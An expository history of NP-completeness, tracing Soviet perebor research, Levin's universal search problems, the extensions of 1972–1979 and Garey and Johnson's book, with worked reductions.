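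Shannon had shown that the hardest functions of n variables need roughly 2ⁿ/n contacts, or about 52,000 for 20 variables, and that almost every function needs nearly that many. Filling in a function's table by tossing a coin will therefore almost certainly produce a hard function. Yablonsky asked whether a procedure without coin tosses could also construct hard functions, and conjectured that it would need perebor, or exhaustive search. Trakhtenbrot told the complexity theorist Michael Sipser in 1992 that Yablonsky had made this conjecture by 1954, before Nash and Gödel wrote their letters, but that he could not recall any publication on it earlier than 1959. Trakhtenbrot reprints this correspondence with Sipser in *From Logic to Theoretical Computer Science*.

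### What Yablonsky proved in 1959

Yablonsky studied collections of functions that are closed under three changes: adding or removing a variable that makes no difference, swapping variables, and fixing a variable as true or false. He proved that if such a collection doesn't contain every function, it leaves out all the hardest ones. There is then a constant σ below 1 such that, for large n, no function of n variables in the collection needs more than about σ × 2ⁿ/n contacts.

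So if a procedure keeps producing functions of nearly the greatest difficulty, the three changes can turn its output into every function. Yablonsky concluded that the procedure must in effect go through all functions, which is perebor. He announced in the title of a paper that perebor was impossible to eliminate, and his former students publicly declared that he had proved the conjecture.

Trakhtenbrot objected that the theorem was not about algorithms or their speed. A function of six variables illustrates the problem, with four variables holding a list of answers and the other two, x and y, selecting one. Fixing the list in different ways gives all 16 functions of x and y. Larger lookup functions give every function of three variables, four variables, and so on. Small circuits compute these lookup functions, so they are not a solution to Yablonsky's problem, but they do have the property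 he relied on, and a machine can write out their tables quickly. Trakhtenbrot noted that a machine can print a suitable sequence of functions at one digit per step. Counting that as perebor would contradict the central idea that perebor is not easy.

In *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin writes that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov also disputed the claim, "sometimes in sharp terms", but does not give Kolmogorov's reasons. Trakhtenbrot still credits Yablonsky with identifying attractive candidates for problems that need perebor, and with seeing that random choices might avoid it.

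### The turn to algorithms in Novosibirsk

In 1960 Trakhtenbrot moved to the new scientific centre near Novosibirsk. There he, his student Janis Barzdin and others developed a theory of running time and memory in parallel with Hartmanis and Stearns. Yablonsky, who by then held influential posts in the bodies that coordinated Soviet mathematics, distrusted this work. He and his circle regarded the theory of algorithms as a theory of diagonalization, with little to offer on problems that called for combinatorial constructions. They had some reason to, since Trakhtenbrot admits that nearly all his group's early results relied on diagonalization and that they had no natural examples of provably hard problems.

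On a visit in the summer of 1963, Kolmogorov explained a new way to measure how complicated a string of digits is, by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten binary digits shorter than the string itself.

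The Novosibirsk group saw that this measure, now called *Kolmogorov complexity*, resembles circuit complexity. Almost all strings are complicated, just as almost all functions are, yet it is hard to construct a particular example of either. There is even a version of Yablonsky's theorem for strings. If the strings in an infinite sequence are almost impossible to compress, their substrings include every finite string. Trakhtenbrot concluded that Yablonsky had found an interesting fact about coding, which by itself implied nothing about perebor.

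Checking a candidate can itself be hard, so in 1966 Trakhtenbrot proposed ignoring the work of checking and counting only the work of dealing with the checker. For example, if a lock with a secret code of 20 binary digits shows only whether a guess is right, a burglar learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it is wrong, and may need about a million guesses. A nondeterministic machine needs only the time to write down the right code. In 1969 Trakhtenbrot's student Mikhail Dekhtiar proved a formal version of this idea by constructing functions f for which a machine that can query an oracle on whether f(x) equals y cannot find f(x) essentially faster than by trying candidates in order.

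In today's terms, Dekhtiar's construction shows that P and NP differ for machines equipped with a suitable oracle. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay stated this explicitly in 1975, and also found an oracle that makes the two classes equal. Together, the results mean that no proof that works unchanged with every oracle can settle P versus NP, which rules out ordinary diagonal arguments. Trakhtenbrot had not looked for an oracle that makes the classes equal. He believed that the real perebor problem was his version, which included the oracle.

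Meanwhile, Grigori Tseitin in Leningrad may have come closer to NP-completeness. In *Leningrad/St. Petersburg (1961–1998)*, Slissenko recalls that Tseitin headed a complexity seminar that began there in March 1967. Tseitin found that many combinatorial problems were equivalent, up to polynomial time, to testing whether a formula is satisfiable or whether it is a tautology. He was reluctant to write out proofs, and this work seems not to have been published. Slissenko does not mention a reduction from *every* problem in NP, the step that made Cook's theorem so powerful.

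### Levin's route to universal problems

Levin worked under Kolmogorov and was excited by the discovery that one universal program can measure complexity almost as well as any other. He noticed that the same idea gives a search algorithm almost as fast as any other. To make this more concrete, he stated it for a single problem, now known as tiling, which involves filling in a grid under rules about neighbouring squares. Every search problem reduces to tiling because a grid can record a computation, as in Cook's proof. Kolmogorov thought the search algorithm was too straightforward to publish, but he was interested in the remark about tiling.

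Levin's roommate, Yuri Alberton, doubted that theory was of much use and pointed to practical methods of optimization. Levin answered that these were only rules of thumb, and that some problems, such as tiling, very likely had no good method. When Alberton dismissed tiling as a toy problem, Levin began reducing tiling to other problems. This account is Levin's recollection, but in his published note he thanked Alberton for "rewarding" discussion.

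Kolmogorov wanted Levin to publish the reductions. Levin considered them of narrow interest and hoped first to cover more popular problems, such as graph isomorphism, circuit minimization and perhaps factoring, but he tried for a long time without success. They eventually agreed that Kolmogorov would support publication of the search algorithm if Levin included the reductions. By then Levin was in serious trouble with the authorities and feared a ban on publishing, so he submitted several papers in the spring of 1972.

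Levin presented the results in 1971, at two seminars in Moscow and one in Leningrad, according to Trakhtenbrot. The journal *Problemy Peredachi Informatsii* received his two-page note *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) on 7 June 1972 and printed it in the third issue of 1973. Cook's and Karp's papers became available in the Soviet Union no earlier than 1973, so Levin almost certainly did not know of them.

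### Six universal problems

The words "sequential search" in the English title are a mistranslation of *perebor*. Trakhtenbrot's survey reprints the translation with corrections.

Levin defines a search problem by a property A(x, y) that an algorithm can test in polynomial time. Given x, the task is to find some y that has the property and is at most polynomially longer than x. In the seating problem, x is the guest list with its quarrels and y is a seating plan. The yes-or-no versions, which ask only whether such a y exists and which Levin calls "quasi-search" problems, are the problems in NP.

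Because Levin wanted solutions and not just answers, his reductions consist of three polynomial-time algorithms. The reduction from three tables to four illustrates them:

- One algorithm translates the input, by adding Fred to the guest list.
- Another translates solutions forwards, by seating Fred alone at a fourth table.
- The last translates solutions back, by removing Fred and his table from a plan for four.

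A Karp reduction needs only the algorithm that translates the input.

Levin calls a problem *universal* if every search problem reduces to it, and lists six.

| Levin's problem | Nearest problem on Karp's list |
|---|---|
| Choose a given number of 500-element sets from a list so that together they cover everything | Set covering |
| Given part of a Boolean function's table, find an "or" of "and"s of a given size that agrees with it | None |
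| Decide whether a logical formula is provable or refutable | SAT |
| Map one network onto another so that joined points stay joined | Chromatic number, in essence a special case |
| Find a copy of one network inside another | Clique, a special case |
| Fill a grid with numbers from 1 to 100, given its border and rules about neighbours | None |

Levin's first theorem implies that if even one search problem takes longer than polynomial time, so do these six. He added that the method would readily give similar results for many other important problems. Judging by the numbers 500 and 100, he was not looking for the simplest versions. But the blog post *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) says the note contains "not a single proof".

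Levin cited Yablonsky's work as a serious argument that perebor (exhaustive search) is unavoidable, but wrote that nobody had yet proved this. Circuit minimization, Yablonsky's original problem, is not on Levin's list. He had proved completeness only for a simpler kind of minimization, in which the function's table is incomplete. In 1984 there was still no proof that circuit minimization is NP-complete. Trakhtenbrot thought it most likely is not, and that the long Soviet concentration on it "might have looked like a false strategy".

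### The optimal search algorithm

In his second theorem, Levin stated that every search problem has an algorithm that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor and an added polynomial amount of time. He did not describe the algorithm in the note, but it works by running all possible programs at once and giving each a fixed share of the time.

Suppose the host wants a seating plan and has a numbered list of every program that could be written. Each program must check its plan against the quarrels before announcing it. The host runs the programs one step at a time, in this order:

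| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that runs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Program 1 gets half of all the steps, program 2 a quarter, program 3 an eighth, and so on. Suppose program 3 finds and checks a plan in 1,000 steps. Its thousandth step is step 7,996 of the whole schedule, so the host has a plan by then, even if programs 1 and 2 never produce anything useful. If program 3 needs a million steps for a larger party, the host waits about eight million. The factor of eight stays the same however large the party is, and the host never needs to know which program is fast.

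Levin's later version gives each program a share of the computing time that depends on the program's length. This amounts to trying candidates in order of the length of the program that produces them plus the logarithm of its running time. Trakhtenbrot points out the irony that a form of perebor, or exhaustive search, is optimal. Nobody knows whether this algorithm finds seating plans in polynomial time whenever they exist, but it does if P equals NP.

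Levin's algorithm is useless in practice because a program of 1,000 binary digits gets roughly one step in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the "constant" factor about 10³⁰¹. Slissenko was impressed when Levin described the algorithm to him, but came to consider this notion of optimality "more than dubious" because of that factor. The guarantee also covers only inputs that have a solution. If no seating plan exists, the schedule above runs forever.

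Few people noticed the theorem. Even Trakhtenbrot's group in Novosibirsk never learned how Levin's algorithm worked, and one of its members, Vladimir Sazonov, published his own algorithm in 1980. In *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*, Gurevich calls the result "virtually unknown", partly because the note was hard to read and gave no proof.

### Reception and the refused doctorate

People who heard Levin speak understood at once that his work was important. In April 1972, Barzdin telephoned Trakhtenbrot from a hotel in Novosibirsk to say that Levin had just told him of "a turning point" in the study of perebor. The seminar audience in Novosibirsk reacted similarly.

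V'yugin (2019), a friend and collaborator of Levin's, writes in the memoir *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)* that the note went "almost unnoticed" in print. In March 1973, the audience at a conference in Armenia for Kolmogorov's seventieth birthday had still not heard of Cook's and Karp's results. Johnson writes that when Soviet theorists took up NP-completeness later that year, they did so mainly through Cook's and Karp's papers. Levin had little influence on anyone who had not heard him in person.

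Levin had come to Novosibirsk to promote his doctoral dissertation, which the mathematics institute there was considering. The institute rejected it, although Kolmogorov and all the reviewers had reported favourably. Slissenko dates the rejection to "somewhere in 1973" and calls the institute's council anti-Semitic, while Trakhtenbrot says the council acted on political accusations. The KGB and the Communist Party had already kept Levin, who is of Jewish origin, out of graduate school in 1970. The dissertation, later translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), is about Kolmogorov complexity, so the institute was not judging his theorem about search problems. Levin emigrated in 1978 and received a doctorate in the United States in 1979.

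### Why the note had so little effect

Official hostility limited Levin's following. V'yugin recalls that Levin could not supervise students, and that after he emigrated, Soviet authors could cite his papers only if they kept his name out of the main text. Supporters of the algorithmic approach suffered too. Trakhtenbrot reports that Barzdin's higher doctorate was held up for years because he did not share Yablonsky's scientific preferences. Levin's results still appeared in a reputable journal and reached the leading seminars.

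Isolation explains why Western researchers were slow to hear of Levin, but not why Soviet researchers, who had his note in their own language, learned the subject from two American papers. The isolation was also incomplete, since Albert Meyer regularly mailed conference proceedings from the United States to Slissenko and Trakhtenbrot.

The note's brevity probably mattered more. Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024) remarks that Russian papers of the time "famously had no proofs". Trakhtenbrot found the Russian wording perfectly clear. But the note contained no worked reduction that someone could imitate to show that a seventh problem was universal, whereas Cook's paper had several and Karp's had twenty.

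The number of problems doesn't fully explain this either, because Levin listed six and Cook in effect only three. Cook's theorem became a sensation only after Karp applied it to well-known optimization problems. In the Soviet Union, many of the people who knew such problems best belonged to Yablonsky's school and distrusted the theory of algorithms, which may be why nobody there applied Levin's result in the same way. Levin could have written more reductions himself, but he did not think them worth publishing. He now believes that his work would have remained obscure forever without Cook and Karp.

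## How other researchers extended the method from 1972 to 1979

When Karp presented the 21 problems at IBM in March 1972, David Johnson, a graduate student in the audience, had already proved that *bin packing* is NP-complete. Albert Meyer had suggested the problem to him only a month earlier, after reading a preprint about it by Michael Garey, Ronald Graham and Jeffrey Ullman. As Johnson recalls, Meyer told him that he needed only to be clever, not to know anything. Johnson mentioned the proof to Karp at lunch.

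### Johnson's proof for bin packing

Bin packing is the problem of deciding whether k bins of size 1 can hold a given list of items, none larger than 1. It is in NP because a packing is easy to check. The reduction starts from partition, a problem on Karp's list, in which the question is whether some of the given numbers add up to half the total.

The numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 add up to 18. Dividing each by 9, half the total, gives items of size 1/3, 4/9, 5/9 and 2/3. The bin packing question is whether two bins of capacity 1 can hold them. The items have a total size of 2, so a packing must fill both bins exactly, and the original numbers in each bin then add up to 9. Here 3 and 6 go in one bin and 4 and 5 in the other. Conversely, any split of the numbers into two groups with equal sums gives a packing. The numbers 3, 4, 5 and 8 add up to 20, but no selection of them adds up to 10, so the corresponding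 items need a third bin.

If one number is more than half the total, its item would be too large for any bin. The answer to the partition problem is then no, so the translation can output three items of size 1 and two bins, a packing problem whose answer is also no.

Karp showed polite interest. While describing his proof, Johnson was embarrassed to realize how trivial it was next to Karp's. Johnson's proof was short because Karp's paper had already linked SAT to partition through five reductions, which Johnson did not have to repeat.

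### New problems and shorter proofs

In *On Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, an MIT report, Herrmann (1973) credited Sartaj Sahni of Cornell and others with extending the list, and added some problems about flows through networks. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a possible flow if each pipe can carry any amount between a lower and an upper limit. Herrmann changed the rule so that a pipe can have two separate ranges.

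Suppose several pipes run from a source to a junction, and one pipe leads out. The first pipe must carry either 0 or 3 units, the second either 0 or 4, and so on through a list of numbers. The outgoing pipe must carry exactly 9. A flow that meets these requirements exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to 9, so deciding whether there is one means solving Karp's knapsack problem.

Herrmann used a cost to get the same effect, forcing each pipe to be empty or full. For example, if a flow of f through a pipe of capacity 5 costs f × (5 − f), then a flow of 2 costs 6, but a flow of 0 or 5 costs nothing. The total cost is therefore zero only when every pipe is empty or full. Herrmann also shortened some of Karp's proofs, for example by reducing 3SAT directly to exact cover, where Karp had gone through graph colouring.

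These results were by-products of Herrmann's unsuccessful search for a general test of whether a problem is NP-complete or solvable in polynomial time.

Sahni's *Computationally Related Problems* (1974) added problems from game theory, artificial intelligence and nonlinear programming. In 1975 Karp listed 25 problems in a journal article, including some that Garey and Johnson had contributed. The list was a selection, so it is a poor measure of how many problems researchers had classified by then. Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan's survey for optimization researchers, *Computational Complexity of Discrete Optimization Problems* (1977), gives a rough idea of the pace. The papers it cites for new NP-completeness proofs include three dated 1975 and seven dated 1976, although the survey covers only typical examples and journals often printed results years late.

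### Thousands of scheduling problems

Scheduling suited the method especially well because it has many closely related problems. There may be one machine or several, jobs may or may not be interruptible, and some jobs may have to wait for others. The goal may be to finish everything early, to keep the total delay small or to have few late jobs. Brucker, Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan surveyed and extended the early results in *Complexity of Machine Scheduling Problems*.

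On 22 September 1975, Karp, Eugene Lawler, Jan Karel Lenstra and Ben Lageweg met in Amsterdam to choose a present for Alexander Rinnooy Kan, who was about to receive a doctorate. *At Play in the Fields of Scheduling Theory* (Lawler, Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan, 1982) recounts that somebody jokingly proposed a bound volume classifying every type of scheduling problem as easy, NP-hard or unresolved. Lageweg wrote a program to produce it.

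The program relied on many of the problems being special cases of others. If a special case is NP-hard, so is the general problem, and if the general problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so does the special case. In *Computer Aided Complexity Classification of Combinatorial Problems*, Lageweg, Lawler and colleagues (1981) demonstrated this on 120 types of single-machine problem. Eight results about easy problems and twelve about hard ones were enough to settle 115 of them.

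The first run also listed the open problems most worth attacking. Many turned out to be easy to settle, and the group resolved a number of them before presenting the volume in January 1976. By 1982 the program covered 4,536 types, of which 81% were NP-hard, 9% easy and 10% open. Lawler and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages depend on how the group divided the subject. They also wondered whether computers might one day search for reductions, but thought this was beyond the artificial intelligence of the time.

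Once scheduling researchers knew that a problem was NP-hard, they could stop trying to rewrite it as a network flow problem or a linear program and work on a better search or a good approximation instead. The proofs also helped with this work, because a reduction often showed which feature made the problem hard. Dropping that feature gave an easier problem whose solution put a limit on how good any schedule for the original problem could be.

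Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan noticed that problems often become hard when some quantity rises from two to three, such as the number of terms in a clause or colours in a network. They could not classify a two-machine scheduling problem in which every operation takes one unit of time, and offered a chocolate windmill to anyone who could.

NP-completeness can depend on large numbers. For example, an algorithm for partition goes through the numbers one at a time and records every total it can reach. For t numbers and a target of b, this takes about t × b steps, which is fast if b is a thousand but impractical if b has a hundred digits. In 1975 Garey and Johnson proved that *3-partition*, which asks whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums, stays NP-complete even when the numbers are small. Reductions from 3-partition show that a scheduling problem is hard even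 if all its jobs are short.

### Complete problems for memory

Researchers applied the same method to other classes of problem. *PSPACE* is the class of decision problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a machine can try every proof in turn and reuse the same memory. A problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

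In 1973 Larry Stockmeyer and Meyer identified the standard example, a version of SAT in which each variable comes with "for every" or "there exists". Consider this statement:

For every x there exists a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y).

It is true, because y can always be chosen as the opposite of x. If the order is reversed, so that one y must work for every x, the statement is false. Ordinary SAT is the special case in which every variable comes with "there exists".

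A machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, so Cook's grid, with one row per step, would need exponentially many rows. The proof instead repeatedly halves the run. The formula is true when there is a middle row such that, for both halves of the run, the machine can get from that half's first row to its last. Using "for every" lets the formula cover both halves with one description, so each halving adds only about one row's worth of symbols. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs only 100 halvings.

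The alternation of "for every" and "there exists" resembles a game in which one player tries to make the formula true and the other to make it false. Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan report that this resemblance led to a series of PSPACE-completeness proofs for games, including one by Shimon Even and Tarjan in 1976 for a generalized version of the board game Hex. Nobody had proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, so these results were conditional too.

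### When even a rough answer is hard

An NP-complete problem might still have a fast algorithm that finds a nearly optimal solution. In *P-Complete Approximation Problems* (1976), Sahni and Gonzalez proved that the general travelling salesman problem has no such algorithm unless P equals NP.

The usual reduction from the Hamiltonian circuit problem, with distances of 1 between joined points and 2 between all others, is not enough to prove this. With five cities, the shortest tour has length 5 if the network has a Hamiltonian circuit, and at least 6 otherwise. An algorithm guaranteed to find a tour at most twice as long as the shortest could return a tour of length 6 in either case, so the result would not show whether the network has a Hamiltonian circuit.

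Sahni and Gonzalez replaced the 2 with a larger number, such as 10. If the network has a round trip, the shortest tour still has length 5, so the algorithm must return one of length 10 or less. If it has none, every tour uses at least one long connection and has length at least 4 + 10 = 14. The length of the returned tour therefore shows whether the network has a round trip. If an algorithm is guaranteed to return a tour at most c times the shortest length, a long distance of c × n is enough for n cities. That number has few digits, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time.

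The construction depends on unrealistic distances, in which a direct trip may have length 10 even though a detour through other cities has length 2. The proof fails if no direct trip is longer than a detour. For this case, Nicos Christofides found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1976 whose tours are at most 50% longer than the shortest. Many practical programs for the general problem use local search, which repeatedly makes small changes that shorten a tour. In *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1976), Papadimitriou and Steiglitz showed that, unless P equals NP, a local search whose steps each take polynomial time can stop at a tour arbitrarily longer than the shortest.

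Other NP-complete problems are much easier to approximate. In an earlier conference paper, *P-Complete Problems and Approximate Solutions* (1974), the same two researchers considered dividing the points of a network into k groups so that the lines between groups have the greatest possible total weight. Their algorithm takes the points one at a time and puts each into the group to which its lines have the least weight so far. At most 1/k of the total weight of all lines stays inside the groups. With ten groups, the algorithm therefore gets at least 90% of the best possible total, in linear time.

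Johnson's reduction for bin packing gives a different limit, a ratio of 3/2. An algorithm that always used fewer than 3/2 times the minimum number of bins would use fewer than three whenever two were enough, and would therefore solve partition. Johnson recalls that such results remained fairly rare until 1991, when work on probabilistically checkable proofs produced a much more powerful way to create gaps like the one between two bins and three.

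### Counting solutions

In 1979 Leslie Valiant applied the idea of completeness to counting. The class *#P*, pronounced "sharp P", contains the problems of counting how many proofs a polynomial-time checker accepts for a given input. For the seating problem, this means counting the acceptable seating plans. A fast solution to any #P-complete problem would give a fast solution to every problem in #P.

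Cook's grid formula already works for counting, because each accepted proof produces exactly one run of the checker and so exactly one assignment that makes the formula true. Converting the formula to 3SAT can change the count. If a and c are both true, the variable z added to split "a or b or c or d" can be either true or false, so one solution becomes two. A reduction can therefore be correct for yes-or-no questions and still give the wrong count. In this case, extra clauses that fix the value of z correct the count.

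Valiant's most surprising example was the problem of pairing n men with n women when only certain couples are acceptable. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a complete pairing if there is one, but counting the complete pairings is #P-complete. So an easy decision problem can have a counting version at least as hard as any problem in NP.

### Problems between P and NP-complete

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P ≠ NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete, although many had turned out to be one or the other. He built such a problem from SAT by keeping formulas of some lengths and excluding the rest. He chose the lengths by going through lists of all polynomial-time algorithms and all polynomial-time translations, so that no algorithm solves the problem and no translation reduces SAT to it.

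1. Start with the same answers as SAT, and continue to longer formulas until the first algorithm on the list makes a mistake. It must make one eventually, because otherwise it would solve SAT.
2. Then make the answer no for every formula, until the first translation fails as a reduction from SAT to the new problem. It must fail eventually. Otherwise SAT would reduce to a problem with only finitely many yes answers, which is easy, and SAT would be easy too.
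3. Return to SAT's answers until the second algorithm makes a mistake, then switch to no until the second translation fails, and so on.

The problem is not in P because every polynomial-time algorithm gets some answer wrong, and it is not NP-complete because every translation from SAT fails. For the problem to stay in NP, a checker must be able to tell quickly whether SAT is switched on at length n. Ladner's construction therefore spends only a limited time, depending on n, looking for mistakes on much shorter formulas, which delays each switch but doesn't prevent it.

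Ladner's problem is artificial, like the problem in the time hierarchy theorem. Ladner's theorem doesn't show that any familiar problem is intermediate, but it does mean that researchers may fail to classify a problem because it is intermediate, not because they lack ingenuity. Lawler and colleagues thought some of their unclassified scheduling problems might be neither easy nor NP-hard, and were frustrated that nobody had a way to prove this. Still, Papadimitriou counts the scarcity of unclassified problems among the reasons for the success of NP-completeness.

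Thomas Schaefer explained part of that scarcity in 1978. In Schaefer's version of SAT, a fixed, finite set of rule types replaces the clauses. One rule type might require that exactly one of three variables is true. An input applies these rules to variables, as often as needed, and asks whether some assignment obeys them all. Schaefer proved that such a problem is in P if all its rule types fit at least one of these descriptions:

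- Making every variable true obeys every rule, or making every variable false does.
- Clauses of at most two terms can express every rule.
- Clauses with at most one variable that is not negated can express every rule. An algorithm can start with every variable false and change one to true only when a clause forces it to. The mirror image, with at most one negated variable per clause, works too.
- Every rule amounts to requiring that an odd or an even number of certain variables are true. These are linear equations in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the usual method of elimination solves them.

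In every other case the problem is NP-complete, such as when the only rule type is "exactly one of these three variables is true". If the rule also allows all three to be true, the problem becomes trivial, because making every variable true satisfies every rule.

For this family, Schaefer's theorem provides the kind of general test Herrmann had looked for in 1973. It is consistent with Ladner's theorem because Ladner's problem restricts formulas by length rather than by the types of rule they contain. In 2017 Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently extended the result from two values, true and false, to any fixed, finite number of values, so it also covers problems like seating guests at a fixed number of tables.

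## Garey and Johnson's book and column

The first NP-completeness proofs appeared before the property had an agreed name. Cook had not named the hardest problems in NP, and Karp had called them "polynomial complete". In October 1973 Donald Knuth, who had hosted Karp's first seminar on the subject, wrote to many of the experts asking them to vote on a better term.

### The vote on a name

Knuth offered three adjectives, "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous", and left room for other suggestions. The blog post *By Any Other Name Would Be Just As Hard* (2010) picks "hard-ass", short for "hard as satisfiability", as the best reply. Johnson had joined Bell Labs that summer, and answering Knuth was one of his first collaborations with Michael Garey. Johnson recalls that neither of them much liked Knuth's terms, so they wrote in "NP-complete", as some others did.

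Knuth's article on the result appeared in January 1974. He gave up his own proposals and declared "NP-complete" the winner, with "NP-hard" as the broader term. He had wanted a word for a mass audience and found "NP-hard" a little too technical, though usable. dblp's *SIGACT News (ACM), Volume 6* lists a two-page postscript on NP-hard problems in the April issue.

The winning terms had the advantage of extending to other classes, as in "PSPACE-complete". The older vocabulary took a few years to disappear. In 1976, Sahni and Gonzalez still used "P-complete" in a title, a term that now refers to the hardest problems *within* P.

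### Writing the book

*Computers and Intractability* grew out of a suggestion for a different book. In April 1976, Johnson spoke about approximation algorithms at a conference at Carnegie-Mellon University. During a coffee break, an editor from Prentice-Hall proposed that he and Garey write a book on that subject. They realized that readers would first need a book on NP-completeness, and had almost decided to write it by the time they left. W. H. Freeman published it in 1979, and they never wrote the book on approximation.

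Johnson copied results by hand onto file cards, which he kept in a plastic box. He and Garey also asked other researchers to send in their results, and many did. When they noticed an interesting gap in the literature, they often filled it themselves and cited the proof as "[Garey and Johnson, unpublished]". Johnson later admitted that this was unhelpful. Readers of the book had to trust these results or prove them again. Johnson had kept notes on the proofs in the same box, and in 2012 he thought that most of them could still be reconstructed.

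### Looking up a problem

The catalogue fills the last third of the book. Its entries fall under twelve headings, including graph theory, scheduling, databases, and games and puzzles.

A typical entry is multiprocessor scheduling, number SS8. It first defines the input, which is a list of jobs with their running times, a number of machines and a deadline. The question is whether the machines can finish every job by the deadline. The entry then names the problem that the proof starts from, in this case partition. Comments follow on variants of the problem:

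- With only two machines, the problem is still NP-complete, but an algorithm solves it quickly if the running times are small numbers.
- If the number of machines can vary, the problem is NP-complete even when the running times are small, because 3-partition is a special case.
- If all the jobs take equally long, the problem is easy.

These comments are useful because a researcher's problem rarely matches an entry exactly. Someone whose jobs all take an hour would learn that this hardness result does not apply to their problem.

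Garey and Johnson explain why someone would look up a problem with a story about an employee whose boss wants a fast way to design "bandersnatches". After some weeks, the employee has found nothing much better than trying every design. A proof that no fast method exists would be an excellent excuse, but nobody knows how to prove this for such problems. If the problem is NP-complete, the employee can at least tell the boss that he can't find an efficient algorithm but "neither can all these famous people", so hiring another expert would not help.

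The company still needs its designs, so Garey and Johnson advise the employee to do as the scheduling researchers did and look for a method that handles special cases, is usually fast, or meets most of the specifications.

### Three ways to prove a problem NP-complete

The book teaches readers to write their own proofs for problems that are not in the catalogue. It starts with six problems from Karp's list: 3SAT, 3-dimensional matching, vertex cover, clique, Hamiltonian circuit and partition. It then sorts proofs into three types. Sweedyk (2001) ranks these as easy, medium and hard in the lecture slides *CS140*.

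The easy type of proof is *restriction*, which shows that the new problem contains a known NP-complete problem as a special case. In *The NP-Completeness Challenge*, Skiena gives the example of finding a path of length k in a network without visiting any point twice. If k is one less than the number of points, the path has to visit all of them. This special case is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is known to be NP-complete. Johnson's proof for bin packing also used restriction.

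*Local replacement* changes each small part of the input separately. The reduction from SAT to 3SAT works this way, splitting one long clause at a time. Some of these proofs also add an extra piece that constrains all the others. For example, Partition reduces to the problem of scheduling jobs on one machine without interrupting any of them, where each job has an earliest starting time and a deadline. The numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 18, become jobs of 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours that can run at any time between hour 0 and hour 19. One extra job takes an hour and must start at hour 9.

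There are 19 hours of work and 19 hours to do it in, so the machine can never be idle. The jobs before the extra one must therefore take nine hours in total, and so must the jobs after it. Here the machine can do the 3-hour and 6-hour jobs first and the other two afterwards. In general, a schedule exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

*Component design* builds several kinds of gadget, some to represent choices and others to test them. Karp reached vertex cover by way of clique, but the lecture slides *NP-Completeness Proofs* reduce 3SAT to it directly. The question is again whether a given number of guards, standing at junctions, can watch every street. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the town has three kinds of street:

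- Each variable x becomes a street between two junctions, called "x" and "not x". At least one of them needs a guard, and the guard's position gives the variable's value.
- Each clause becomes a triangle of streets, with a corner for each of its three terms. Watching a triangle takes at least two guards.
- A street joins each corner of a triangle to the variable junction with the same name.

The town may hire n + 2m guards, which leaves exactly one for each variable and two for each triangle. Every triangle then has one corner without a guard. A street leads from that corner to a variable junction, so that variable's guard must stand at the junction, which makes the corner's term true. Each clause therefore has a true term.

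Conversely, if some assignment satisfies the formula, the guards can stand at the junctions it makes true and at two corners of each triangle, leaving one true corner empty. A formula with three variables and three clauses gives 15 junctions, 21 streets and 9 guards.

### Sales, citations and a prize

Garey and Johnson had promised their publisher 5,000 sales, which they considered optimistic. By 2012 the book had sold more than 50,000 copies, and Google Scholar counted about 40,000 citations. Columbia University's *In Memoriam* put the citation count above 55,000 when Johnson died in March 2016. The National Academy of Engineering's memorial tribute, *David S. Johnson*, gives 57,000 and suggests that the book may be the most cited work in computer science. Some of these citations are probably conventional, since authors who say a problem is NP-hard need something to cite.

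The book also won the 1979 Lanchester Prize, an award in operations research. That field studies how to plan and schedule efficiently. According to the prize citation on INFORMS's *David S. Johnson* page, almost every paper in the field on a hard combinatorial optimization problem already mentioned that the problem was NP-complete. This is better evidence of the book's reach than the citation count, because it comes from people whose main interest was solving the problems.

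### The twelve open problems

The catalogue ends with twelve problems that nobody had been able to classify. *And Then There Were Two* (2011) reviews what became of them.

| Problem | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Can a list of linear inequalities all hold? | In P, 1979 |
| Spanning tree parity | If the lines of a network come in pairs, can a loop-free set that connects every point use both or neither of each pair? | In P, by 1980 |
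| Total unimodularity | Does every square block of a matrix have determinant −1, 0 or 1? | In P, 1980 |
| Chordal graph completion | Can at most k new lines give every loop of four or more points a shortcut? | NP-complete, 1981 |
| Chromatic index | Can k colours colour the lines so that any two that meet are different? | NP-complete, 1981 |
| Partial order dimension | Can k complete rankings agree on exactly the comparisons in a partial one? | NP-complete, 1981 |
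| Graph genus | Can a network be drawn without crossings on a surface with k holes? | NP-complete, 1988 |
| Subgraph homeomorphism | Does a network contain a fixed pattern, if the pattern's lines can stretch into paths? | In P |
| Composite number | Does a number have a factor other than 1 and itself? | In P, 2002 |
| Minimum weight triangulation | Can lines of total length at most k divide a set of points into triangles? | NP-complete, 2006 |
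| Graph isomorphism | Are two networks the same apart from the names of their points? | Open |
| Three-processor scheduling | Can three machines finish a list of equally long jobs by a deadline, if some jobs must wait for others? | Open |

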